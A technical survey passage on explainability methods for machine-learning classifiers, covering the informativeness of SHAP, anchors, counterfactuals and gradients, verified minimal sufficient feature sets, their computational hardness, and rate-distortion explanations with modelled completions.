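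Marginal SHAP scores are not informative for trees of unlimited depth when features are continuous, even though, unlike the gradient, they depend on the model's outputs far from x. They depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. When features are continuous, such inputs have probability zero. A tree can therefore keep the required outputs at those inputs, fit the sample in tiny leaves elsewhere, and correct the average in some unused region.

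This proof depends on the features being continuous. It fails in the three-bit example, where seven of the eight inputs share a value with (1,1,1).

Shallow trees again behave differently. If a sample uses all the leaves, it also fixes most of the tree's outputs elsewhere, and with them the average. The sum of the SHAP scores reveals the true average, which rules out some labellings. The same reasoning works for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, but Günther and colleagues also give a counterexample for such functions. Suppose there are two features, all the data have x1 = x2, and every function in the class averages zero. SHAP evaluates the model at inputs where x1 and x2 differ, and the outputs there can produce the required scores without affecting the model's decisions on real data.

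The table lists the main results with their assumptions. All the gradient results also assume a closed and bounded input space with x in its interior.

| Explanation | Model class | Data and sample size | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions into [−1, 1] | positive density, any n | no |
| Gradient | gradient at most α, changing at a rate of at most β | positive density, any n | yes |
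| Gradient with assurance for a ball | gradient at most α | positive density, n > 1 | yes |
| Weak counterfactual | trees of any depth, continuous or differentiable functions | density, any n | no |
| Weak counterfactual | trees of depth at most K | positive density, n ≥ 2^K − 1 | yes |
| Weak counterfactual and its output | Lipschitz functions | positive density, any n | yes |
| Strong counterfactual | trees of any depth, continuous or differentiable functions | positive density, any n | yes |
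| Anchor, precision below 1 | trees of any depth | density, any n | no |
| Anchor, precision below 1 | trees of depth at most K | positive density, n large enough | yes |
| Anchor, precision 1 | trees of any depth | positive density, positive coverage, any n | yes |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | density, any n | no |
| SHAP | trees of depth at most K | positive density, n large enough | yes |

In August 2025 the paper was titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a claim that its own results on strong counterfactuals and perfect anchors contradict. The current title is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, and the abstract now limits the negative claim to "many popular explanation algorithms". The main examples are still gradients and counterfactuals on differentiable functions, and SHAP and anchors on decision trees.

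A simple model does not guarantee an informative explanation either. A user who already knows that the model is linear with every weight equal to 1 learns nothing from its gradient.

### Does an uninformative explanation teach the user nothing?

Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Some of their own examples suggest that it isn't necessary. For instance, their definition classes an anchor with precision 0.99 on a deep tree as uninformative. Yet if a randomly drawn applicant satisfies the anchor's rule, the model gives her the same class as x with 99% probability. By the standard of precision or mutual information, this is an excellent explanation.

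The two conclusions differ because Rademacher complexity is computed by drawing the sample first and then choosing the function, so some tree can always have its 1% of exceptions fall on the sampled points. In practice, the developer fixes the model before the next applicant arrives, so the exceptions can't be chosen to include her. The definition measures only what an explanation rules out with certainty on a finite sample, not what it makes improbable.

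SHAP scores on deep trees show the same gap. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1, their sign gives the class, and the scores imply an average output of 0.98. Then at most 2% of inputs can get the negative class, because each negative output is at least 1 below the maximum. This tells the user a good deal about the model, yet the Rademacher complexity stays at 1. If the average is exactly 1, the model must return 1 almost everywhere and the complexity drops to 0. The proposition on deep trees omits this exception.

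Weak counterfactuals can fail the definition and still fully answer the user's question. A rejected applicant who learns that the model would approve her with 2,000 less debt knows that she has recourse. This counterfactual fails the definition because it describes the model's output at only a single input, which has probability zero, but that may be the only input she cares about.

The result for gradients holds up better against this criticism. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient describes its behaviour in some neighbourhood of x, but she doesn't know how large that neighbourhood is, so she cannot conclude anything about a particular change to her input or about a given share of other inputs. Individual SHAP scores on deep trees are similarly limited, because only their sum carries over to inputs that share no feature value with x.

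In other cases the definition is too weak. Both proofs that SHAP is informative, for shallow trees and for grids, use only the average output that the scores reveal, so a provider could satisfy the definition by reporting this average and nothing about any feature. The definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however small, as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure the amount of information, and ask which values of β still allow practically useful explanations. For a slope of 1, a β of 1,000 guarantees the direction of change only within a distance of 0.001.

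### The purpose of an explanation

Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation necessarily restricts what the model can do at inputs other than x, because explanation algorithms themselves evaluate the model at other inputs. This is their reply to the objection that such an explanation should inform the user only about the decision at x. They also want to judge an algorithm by its explanations across many inputs. Their negative result for gradients extends to any finite number of explanations, since one can change the function separately near each explained input.

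They say their negative results are more powerful because they deliberately do not specify what the user wants to know. This holds for questions about the model's outputs on a finite random sample, where every labelling remains possible, but not for questions about probabilities or one chosen input, as the anchor and the counterfactual show. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a definition of explanation should instead start from the explanation's purpose, such as debugging, auditing or supporting a decision. In their survey of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. They had a language model classify the papers, and its answers agreed with theirs in 88% of 25 spot checks.

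The choice of definition affects the practical advice. Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They also doubt that such explanations are fit for auditing or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act. Their demand for extra assurances is well founded for gradients, but "any tangible information" overstates what the propositions prove for anchors and counterfactuals.

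Later work still calls for more context. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) responds to the gap between what explanations appear to convey and what they provide. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) looks beyond single inputs for a different reason, because it finds that LIME and local Shapley values cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when they are computed exactly and the features are independent.

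Ruling out functions helps an auditor check whether a provider has described its model honestly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example with two features, income and gender, in which raising income above 50,000 moves people of one gender into the preferred class and people of the other gender out of it. A linear model cannot represent this rule, because a higher income must push its output in the same direction for everyone. If a provider claims to use a linear model but issues one counterfactual in which a higher income helps and another in which it hurts, no linear model fits both, so the auditor knows that the claim or at least one of the explanations is false.

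## Proving that a few features fix the output

Among the explanations Günther and colleagues compared, an anchor with precision 1 narrows down the possible decision trees even when the user has no limit on their depth. Such an anchor is a logical claim that every input satisfying the rule gets the same class, apart from exceptions of probability zero. One can try to prove such a claim with a solver, a program that looks for an input meeting a list of constraints and returns either an example or a proof that none exists.

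Several groups therefore define an explanation as a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Shih, Choi and Darwiche developed this definition for Bayesian-network classifiers in 2018, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied it to neural networks in 2019 under the name "abductive explanation". Katz, Bassan and others have since computed such sets with neural-network verification tools.

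### The deletion algorithm

A set of features is sufficient for an input x if every completion of those features gets the same class as x. It is minimal if removing any single feature breaks this, and minimum if no sufficient set is smaller. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard way to find a minimal set. The method starts with all features and goes through them one at a time. At each step, the solver checks whether some completion gets a different class when that feature can vary along with those already dropped. If none does, the method drops the feature for good. Otherwise, it keeps the feature.

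For x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at the input (1,1,1), the algorithm runs as follows.

| Feature to drop | Features still fixed | Solver's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = x3 = 1 | (0,1,1) has output 0 | keep x1 |
| x2 | x1 = x3 = 1 | no counterexample | drop x2 |
| x3 | x1 = 1 | (1,0,0) has output 0 | keep x3 |

The algorithm returns {x1, x3} after one query per feature. A single pass is enough because fixing fewer features only adds completions. If the algorithm could not drop x1 while x2 and x3 were fixed, it cannot drop x1 later when only x3 is fixed.

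The result depends on the order of the features. If x3 had come before x2, the result would have been {x1, x2}. The order can also change the size of the set. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), starting with x1 gives {x2, x3}, while starting with x2 gives {x1}. Both sets are minimal, but only {x1} is minimum. Finding a minimum set usually takes too much computation, because there can be exponentially many minimal sets to compare. Most tools therefore find a minimal set and choose the order by a heuristic.

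Testing each feature separately against the full input would not work. In the first example, the output stays the same if only x2 or only x3 varies, but it can change if both vary.

### What a minimal sufficient set proves

A sufficient set can settle some questions that attribution scores leave open. If income and debt form a sufficient set for a rejected loan application, then no change to the other features will get the loan approved. This proves that the applicant needs to change her income or debt, but not that a small change will help. Each feature that the algorithm keeps comes with a counterexample, an altered application that the model approves, but that application may differ from hers in many features.

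Minimal sets can also prove that a classifier is biased, even when the decision they explain is unbiased (Darwiche and Hirth 2020, *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*). Suppose that x2 in the three-bit function is a protected attribute such as gender. The decision at (1,1,1) is unbiased, since {x1, x3} fixes it whatever x2 is. But {x1, x2} is also minimal, so x1 = 1 alone does not fix the output. Some input with x1 = 1 therefore gets output 0, and switching its x2 to 1 changes the output to 1. Here, (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) differ only in the protected attribute but get different outputs.

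The proof covers only inputs that share the exact values of the selected features. Different inputs often share the values of binary features, but two photographs practically never have the same brightness at 200 pixels. For images, a sufficient set therefore gives information only about altered versions of the same image. The result of Günther and colleagues for anchors with precision 1 does not apply here, because it requires a rule with positive coverage.

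### What one query costs

Darwiche and Hirth work with a classifier compiled into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same output as the original classifier on every input. Queries on such a diagram are fast, but for some classifiers it is far too large to build.

The proof is harder for a neural network with ReLU units. Each unit either passes its input on or returns zero, and once the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear function that a solver handles easily. If the states of k units depend on the free features, there can be up to 2^k combinations to check, or about 10^30 for 100 such units. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

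Verification tools avoid most of this work by computing bounds. They pass a range for each feature through the network layer by layer to get a range for each class's score. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class, the set is sufficient. But the bounds can be too wide to show this. Suppose the lead of the predicted class is 0.5 + h1 − h2, where the hidden units h1 and h2 always have the same value, between 0 and 1. The true lead is always 0.5, but treating h1 and h2 as independent gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, which includes negative values and so can't prove that the set is sufficient. The tool then has to use tighter bounds or split the problem into cases, such as one ReLU being active or inactive, and bound each case separately.

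Splitting can take a very long time, so practical tools set a time limit, and a query can end without an answer. *VeriX* (2022), an early system for explaining image classifiers in this way, allowed 300 seconds per query. At one query per pixel, an image of 28 by 28 pixels could take up to 65 hours. Other types of network are not necessarily easier to explain. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), a propositional logic solver took on the order of hours to find an explanation, which led to a variant that uses integer arithmetic.

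### Why exact sets grow large

A set of features is sufficient only if fixing them keeps the output the same for every combination of values the other features could take, however unlikely. Consider a classifier that takes a majority vote over 101 binary features, and an input in which all of them are 1. If only 50 features are fixed, the other 51 could all be 0, so every sufficient set has at least 51 features. But if 21 are fixed and fair coin tosses set the rest, the output stays the same more than 99% of the time. With 785 features, a sufficient set needs 393, while 63 are enough to keep the output the same at least 99% of the time. Most of the features in a sufficient set for this classifier are needed only to rule out combinations that would almost never occur.

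The same problem arises with image classifiers. If the fixed features are a few strokes of a handwritten 3, the remaining pixels can be filled in to form an 8, or a noise pattern that the network labels as an 8.

One remedy is to restrict the completions. If the input (1,0,0) cannot occur in the three-bit example, then x1 = 1 is sufficient on its own. Such a constraint removes possible counterexamples, so sufficient sets stay sufficient, and smaller sets may become sufficient. But the proof then depends on the constraint, because x1 = 1 does not guarantee the output if (1,0,0) does occur.

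For neural networks, researchers usually restrict the unselected features to within ε of their original values. *Slice and Explain* (2026) and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still let each one take any value in its full range, but most work on image classifiers uses the smaller region. A two-unit network illustrates the effect:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3)),

with features between 0 and 1, and class 1 whenever the output is above 1/2. On binary inputs it agrees with the three-bit function. At (1,1,1) with ε below 0.5, no permitted change alters the class, so the minimal sufficient set is empty. From 0.5 up to 0.75 it is {x1}. From 0.75 on, it again has two features, x1 and either x2 or x3.

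The same network and input thus have minimal sets of zero, one or two features, depending on ε. A small set may mean that the network relies on few features, or just that the user chose a small ε. An empty set means that the network is robust within ε of the input, but it does not explain the network's decision. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) therefore average their experimental results in *FAME* only over inputs at which the network is not robust.

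### What current tools achieve

Recent tools try to make fewer queries or ones that need less computation. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests features in batches. If half of the remaining features can vary together, one query removes them all. If not, the algorithm splits the batch and tries again. This saves a great deal of time when most features are dispensable, but it takes more queries than testing features one by one when most have to stay. The paper also finds that the size of the final set helps flag incorrect predictions and inputs unlike the training data.

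Bassan and colleagues run the queries on a smaller network, which they build by merging neurons that behave alike and adding an interval to cover the resulting error. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is provably sufficient for the original. A set that is sufficient for the original may not be sufficient for the smaller network, because the intervals widen the output ranges. In a simplified example from the paper, one selected feature gives the merged network output ranges of 4 to 28 for the wrong class and 17 to 59 for the right one. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the feature is sufficient. After the algorithm undoes part of the merging, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which no longer overlap, so the same feature is provably sufficient.

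FAME (Boumazouza and colleagues) uses linear bounds to calculate how much freeing each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead over its rivals. Suppose the lead is 10 over class 1 and 20 over class 2. Freeing feature A could lower these leads by up to 2 and 8, and freeing feature C could lower each by up to 3. Together they lower the leads by at most 5 and 11, which leaves the predicted class ahead, so the algorithm can free both without a further query. It then recomputes the bounds, which are now tighter because fewer features remain undecided, and repeats the process.

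*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) introduces FaVeX. Successive queries are similar, so FaVeX reuses the case distinctions from earlier queries and starts its search for a counterexample from the closest near miss so far. On small networks, this was up to 16 times as fast as batch testing alone.

The table gives average results on three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels), CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object, 1,024 pixels) and GTSRB (traffic signs, 1,024 pixels). "Merging" is the method of Bassan and colleagues, and its set sizes are those it had reached at a time limit.

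| Method | Network | Data | ε | Pixels in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX | 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| FaVeX | 100 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 s |
| FaVeX | 24,600 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 h |
| FaVeX | 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 h |
| FAME | two residual blocks | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 548 | 32 min |
| Merging | layers of 200 sigmoid units | MNIST | 0.01 | 204 | limit of 100 s |
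| Merging | two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 308 | limit of 1,000 s |
| Merging | two convolutional layers | GTSRB | 0.01 | 231 | limit of 10,000 s |

The rows are not directly comparable because the networks, radii and hardware all differ. The largest network has about 17 million parameters. Across only three images, its proofs took an average of seven hours, for sets containing an average of 71% of the image.

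Time limits partly explain the size of these sets, because the standard procedure keeps a feature whenever the query about it times out. On the two larger FaVeX networks, every pixel in the sets was kept for this reason. The sets are still certainly sufficient, but nobody knows whether any pixel in them is necessary.

De Palma and colleagues propose marking such pixels as unknown and letting them vary in later queries. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, this cut the time to 1.8 hours and produced counterexamples for 467 of the 733 pixels in the set. These counterexamples are weaker evidence that a pixel is needed than those from the deletion algorithm, because the unknown pixels may change too. A pixel with a counterexample may be unnecessary once the unknown pixels are fixed. In the paper's nine-feature example, the standard procedure drops the eighth feature, but the new one finds a counterexample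 for it when the unknown seventh feature can vary.

FAME's result on the residual network is likewise sufficient but not provably minimal. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on that network. FAME's first round freed only about 6 pixels on average, and repeatedly tightening the bounds raised this to 476. Boumazouza and colleagues report that FAME gives consistently smaller sets than the batch method on smaller networks, but in their own figures, FAME's sets for a fully connected traffic-sign network averaged 333 pixels, against 313 for the batch method.

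Bassan and colleagues also checked two faster methods that select features by sampling: Anchors, the algorithm that introduced the rules of the same name, and SIS. The sets Anchors selected were sufficient for 25% of MNIST images, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 images, even though the permitted changes were tiny. SIS did worse on all three datasets. Anchors is designed for high precision on random perturbations, so one rare counterexample can make a set fail this test without contradicting the algorithm's own claim. Still, the results show that sampling cannot replace a proof when the user needs every completion covered.

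### Allowing a small share of exceptions

The majority vote suggests accepting a set if its precision is at least some threshold δ < 1. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) compares this with exact sufficiency in experiments on networks with binary weights that distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. Exact sets had between 19 and 30 features on average. Setting δ = 0.99 reduced this to between 9 and 13, but raised the average time from about half a second to between 28 and 345 seconds. An exact query can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a precision query has to establish what share of completions are counterexamples.

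The deletion algorithm also loses its guarantee, because fixing more features can lower precision, although it can never break exact sufficiency. For example, the three-bit function outputs 1 at the input (1,0,1), and with uniform completions the set {x1} has precision 3/4. Adding x2 = 0 lowers the precision to 1/2, because the output is then 1 only if x3 = 1. If δ = 0.7 and the algorithm tries to drop x3 first, it keeps x3 because the precision of {x1, x2} is too low. It then drops x2 and keeps x1, ending with {x1, x3}, even though {x1} alone meets the threshold. A second pass fixes this case, but in general, even when no single feature can be removed from a set, a smaller subset may still meet the threshold.

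The approach works well for simple models. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports sets of about seven features, with provable precision, for most inputs to large decision trees. Explanations from Anchors often included features that the tree had not used for that input.

For images, uniform completions are mostly noise, so precision needs a more realistic source of completions.

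### How hard it is to find a small set

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study the general problem of deciding, given a Boolean circuit with d inputs, an input x and a number k, whether some set of at most k features has precision at least δ under uniform completions. They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all assignments pass a test, and NP^PP contains problems that can be solved by guessing a candidate and then solving a PP problem about it. Here the candidate is the set of features, and the test is whether a completion leaves the circuit's output unchanged. The standard NP^PP problem is to decide whether a formula's first few variables can be set so that most settings of the others satisfy it.

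The result extends to neural networks because ReLU units can implement logic gates. For binary a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a AND b, and 1 − a equals NOT a. A network can therefore implement any Boolean circuit at about the same size.

Accepting an approximately smallest set does not make the problem much easier. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0. The set of all d features is always within a factor of d, so the best polynomial-time guarantee is hardly better than returning the whole input.

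A construction from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment makes a logical formula true, gives the idea:

1. Take a formula with n variables, with NOT only directly in front of variables. Give each variable a "true" block and a "false" block of q features each. The variable counts as true if its "true" block is all ones, and as false if its "false" block is.
2. Add m padding features.
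3. Let the classifier return 1 if the padding is all ones, or if the formula holds and no variable has both of its blocks full.
4. Explain the input in which every feature is 1.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, we can fix the n blocks that encode it. A random completion then changes the output only if it fills an opposite block, which happens with probability at most n/2^q. If no assignment satisfies the formula, only full padding gives output 1, and leaving even one padding feature free lowers the precision to 1/2.

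With n = 20, q = 10 and m = 40,000, some set of 200 features has precision of at least 98% in the first case. In the second case, any set with precision above 1/2 contains at least 40,000 features. An algorithm that always found a set less than 200 times the size of the smallest one would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Increasing m relative to nq brings this factor closer to the total number of features.

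Hoeffding's inequality shows that a proposed set's precision can be estimated from a modest number of samples, but finding the right set among so many candidates is still hard. Like the theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients, this is a worst-case result, and it does not establish how hard the problem is for a trained network and an ordinary input.

### An efficient algorithm for most inputs

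Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid the hardness result by proving a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm needs only query access to the classifier. It is guaranteed to find a precise set for most inputs drawn uniformly at random, rather than a nearly smallest set for every input. The set's size is at most polynomial in the average size, over inputs, of the smallest sufficient set and in the inverse of the permitted error.

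The algorithm computes only the path that x follows through a decision tree that approximates the classifier. At each step it estimates how often changing each feature would change the output, given the features already on the path, and adds the most influential feature. It stops when the output is nearly constant.

In the three-bit example, flipping x1 changes the output for 3/4 of inputs, and flipping either x2 or x3 changes it for 1/4. The path for (1,1,1) therefore starts with x1. Given x1 = 1, flipping either x2 or x3 changes the output half the time. Adding x2 = 1 makes the output constant, so the explanation is {x1, x2}. A user who accepts an error of 1/4 could stop after x1.

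The satisfiability construction is consistent with this. Random inputs to that classifier almost never contain a full block, so it nearly always outputs 0, and even the empty set of features explains that output with high precision. The all-ones input is the difficult one, and an algorithm that only has to succeed on most inputs may fail on it.

For images, however, the guarantee is too weak to use. Even a bound that grew only as the square of the average sufficient set's size would reach 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, once that average was 28. The sets in the table are much larger than 28 pixels, although they only have to withstand small changes. The guarantee also applies only to most inputs drawn uniformly at random, and nearly all of those are noise, so the algorithm could fail on every real photograph without violating the theorem.

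### The dispute over SHAP

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva use sufficient sets to test SHAP. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant if it belongs to none. They show that exact Shapley values can give irrelevant features nonzero scores, rank them above relevant ones, and give relevant features a score of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four up, there is a Boolean function with an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

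An irrelevant feature can have the SHAP score with the largest absolute value. For the function (NOT x1) OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4) at (1,1,1,1), the only minimal sufficient set is {x2, x3, x4}. Feature x1 is irrelevant because it is not in that set. With uniform bits, however, its SHAP score is −17/64, while the other three features each get 15/64.

A relevant feature can also get a score of zero. For example, suppose a classifier returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. For the input (1,1,1), {x1, x2} is a minimal sufficient set, so x1 is relevant. The SHAP scores are 0 for x1, 3/8 for x2 and 1/8 for x3.

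The reply that SHAP scores are correct for what they measure applies here too. In the four-feature example, x1 has a negative score because learning that x1 = 1 lowers the expected output from 9/16 to 1/8, which is strong evidence against the output 1. It ranks first only if features are ranked by absolute value, and ranks last by signed value. In the other example, x1 scores zero because two real effects average out. Learning x1 = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if x2 = 1 is already known, and lowers it by 1/4 if x3 = 1 is already known.

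But many users assume that the features with the largest absolute scores produced the output. In the four-feature example, someone who keeps the top three gets x1 and two of the others. With those fixed, the output still depends entirely on the feature left out, so the precision is 1/2. The three features other than x1 all have lower absolute SHAP scores than x1, yet fixing them together gives a precision of 1.

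## Filling in the missing features with a model of the data

Many researchers judge an explanation on realistic completions instead of filling in the missing features with noise. The simplest way to get these completions is to look up every input in the dataset that contains the selected features and count the classes. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this works for small patches of MNIST digits. But in more complex data, a patch large enough to indicate the class will probably occur only once, so a model of the data has to supply the other completions.

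### Conditional and marginal completion

Suppose an explanation selects some of an input's features. Conditional completion draws the other features from their distribution among inputs that share the selected values. Marginal completion draws them from their overall distribution, ignoring the selected values. A cruder version of marginal completion draws each missing feature independently, which also removes the correlations among the missing features.

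The same classifier, f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), shows how they differ when x1 and x2 are always equal and x3 is independent of them. Each bit is still 1 half the time, but only four inputs can now occur: (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The table gives the expected output v(S) for the input (1,1,1), followed by the Shapley values.

| | Conditional | Marginal, missing features drawn together | Marginal, each drawn separately |
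|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| v(1) | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| v(2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(3) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(12), v(13) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(23) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score of x1 | 1/4 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Score of x2 | 1/4 | 1/24 | 2/24 |
| Score of x3 | 0 | 1/24 | 2/24 |

The last column repeats the scores for three independent bits, because drawing each feature separately ignores the correlation. In the conditional column, x1 and x2 share the credit equally, because anyone who learns that x2 = 1 also learns that x1 = 1 and so knows the output. Learning x3 does not help determine the output.

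The conditional scores describe the classifier and the data together, measuring how much each feature reveals about the output when inputs come from the real distribution. The marginal scores describe the function itself, measuring how its output responds when someone sets a feature and lets the others vary regardless of its value.

A simpler classifier h returns x1 and never uses x2 or x3. It differs from f only at (1,0,0), an input that cannot occur. The conditional scores of h are again 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so x2 gets half the credit in a classifier that does not use it. The marginal scores of h are 1/2, 0 and 0, which correctly show that only x1 has any effect. This is the best argument for marginal completion. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend it by arguing that the inputs of a classifier are causes of its output, and that studying the effect of one cause means setting it by intervention,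 which breaks its link to the others.

The classifiers f and h also provide an argument against marginal completion. They give the same output on every input that can occur, but their marginal scores differ. The positive scores of x2 and x3 under f come entirely from its output at the impossible input (1,0,0). Lundberg and Lee assumed independence, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) estimate the conditional distribution. Frye and colleagues (2020) also argue for keeping completions on the data. Explanations that rely on off-distribution inputs can also be manipulated, as researchers have demonstrated for gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP.

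Which version to use depends on the claim. A guarantee that selected features predict the output on real inputs needs conditional completion. But conditional completion would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses a protected attribute x2, because the conditional scores are identical for a classifier that returns x1 and one that returns x2.

### Rate-distortion explanation

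Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, look for a small set of features that keeps the output nearly constant when random values replace the rest. They fix a reference distribution V and define the distortion of a set S as

D(S) = average of ½ (f(x) − f(y))²,

where y agrees with x on S and takes its other features from a random draw from V. The rate R(ε) is the size of the smallest set with distortion at most ε. Both terms come from the theory of lossy compression. The selected features act as a compressed version of the input, and the distortion measures how badly the classifier's output survives the compression.

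If the output is 0 or 1, the squared difference is also 0 or 1, so D(S) = (1 − precision)/2, with precision measured under V. The method therefore searches for small sets with high precision, but it draws the missing features without conditioning on the selected ones. In the correlated example, x1 = 1 alone has a distortion of 1/8, because the draws for x2 and x3 are both 0 a quarter of the time. Zero distortion requires two features, although x1 = 1 alone determines the output on real data.

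Since finding the smallest set is computationally hard, Macdonald and colleagues relax the problem. Each feature gets a score si between 0 and 1, and the randomised input becomes

yi = si xi + (1 − si) ni,

where n is the draw from V. Gradient descent then minimises the distortion plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores. The distortion equals half the squared difference between f(x) and the average output, plus half the variance of the output. The method thus needs only the mean and variance of the network's output under noise.

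To avoid sampling, it computes these two numbers layer by layer with assumed density filtering. This technique treats the values entering a layer as Gaussian, calculates their mean and variance after the layer, and passes a new Gaussian with that mean and variance to the next layer. The reference distribution is also a Gaussian, fitted to the training images. One variant ignores correlations between pixels, and the other approximates them.

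Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with 99% accuracy and a classifier of STL-10 colour photographs with 93.5%. For an image of a 6, it highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes the digit from a 0 or an 8. To compare methods numerically, they started from random images and restored the original pixels in order of their scores, averaging over 50 test images per dataset. On digits, the distortion fell faster than for any of the seven other methods, including LIME and SHAP. On photographs it fell fastest at first, but other methods did better once more of the image was restored. Because this test estimates the same rate-distortion function that the method minimises, it shows that the optimisation works but doesn't establish that random completions are a good standard.

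Later versions relax some of these choices. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) applies the idea to audio and to simulations of urban environments, and its method can select components of a different representation of the input instead of raw pixels. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions extensions with reference distributions closer to the data.

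### Why the distribution does not stay simple

The Gaussian approximation introduces an error at every ReLU. If the input to a ReLU is a standard normal variable, the output is zero half of the time and has a mean of 0.399. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts about a quarter of its probability on negative values, which a ReLU never returns. A second ReLU would leave the true values unchanged, since none are negative, but the approximated mean would rise to 0.485, about a fifth too high.

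A better family of distributions might avoid this error. If every layer turned a member of the family into another member, one could update a few parameters per layer and get the exact distribution of the output. Macdonald and Wäldchen (2021), in *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions*, prove that no practical family does this. They consider families with finitely many parameters, in which the distribution varies continuously with the parameters, and require them to survive every possible ReLU layer that maps d numbers to d numbers. At least one of the following must then hold:

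- d = 1, so each layer has a single unit;
- every distribution in the family is concentrated on finitely many points;
- the parametrisation is not locally Lipschitz, meaning that in some places a tiny change in the parameters can change the distribution disproportionately.

The proof works by counting dimensions. With two or more units per layer, ReLU layers can flatten a distribution onto a line and then bend the line into a chain of straight segments, whose lengths can be chosen freely apart from one that sets the scale. If the distribution is not confined to finitely many points, the chain can have more free lengths than the family has parameters. A locally Lipschitz map cannot cover a space with more dimensions than its domain, so some of these chains fall outside the family.

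Macdonald and Wäldchen show that each exception occurs by constructing, for each of the three conditions, an invariant family that satisfies that condition and violates the other two. Only the second exception is useful in practice, because a distribution on finitely many points is just a list of samples. The third relies on constructions like space-filling curves, which cover a square with a single line and are useless for computation.

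The theorem leaves a choice between approximating and sampling, but it does not rule out approximations with a known error, or a family that suits the particular layers of one trained network. It also concerns only the calculation, and even an exact calculation would give a misleading answer if V were a poor model of the data.

### Noise that creates a shape

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the danger of independent noise with an entirely black image. If a method selects pixels in the shape of a cat and the rest are filled in with random noise, the result shows a black cat on a noisy background, which a classifier may well recognise. The selected pixels then have high precision under this data model, although the original image contained no cat. Because every pixel was black, the information comes from which pixels the method selected, not from their values.

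Optimisation can produce such masks unintentionally. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) examines explanations that a later version of the rate-distortion method produced for a photograph of a bird. Four variants of the method's optimiser searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserved the class "bird", and all four produced a mask in the shape of a new bird's head. A plain gradient map of the same photograph showed no such head. Conditional completion would probably prevent this, because a realistic model would surround black pixels with more black and the shape would disappear.

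The same effect can distort comparisons between methods. A common test keeps the highest-scoring pixels, replaces the others and checks whether the classifier still predicts the same class. This test favors masks whose shape depicts the object.

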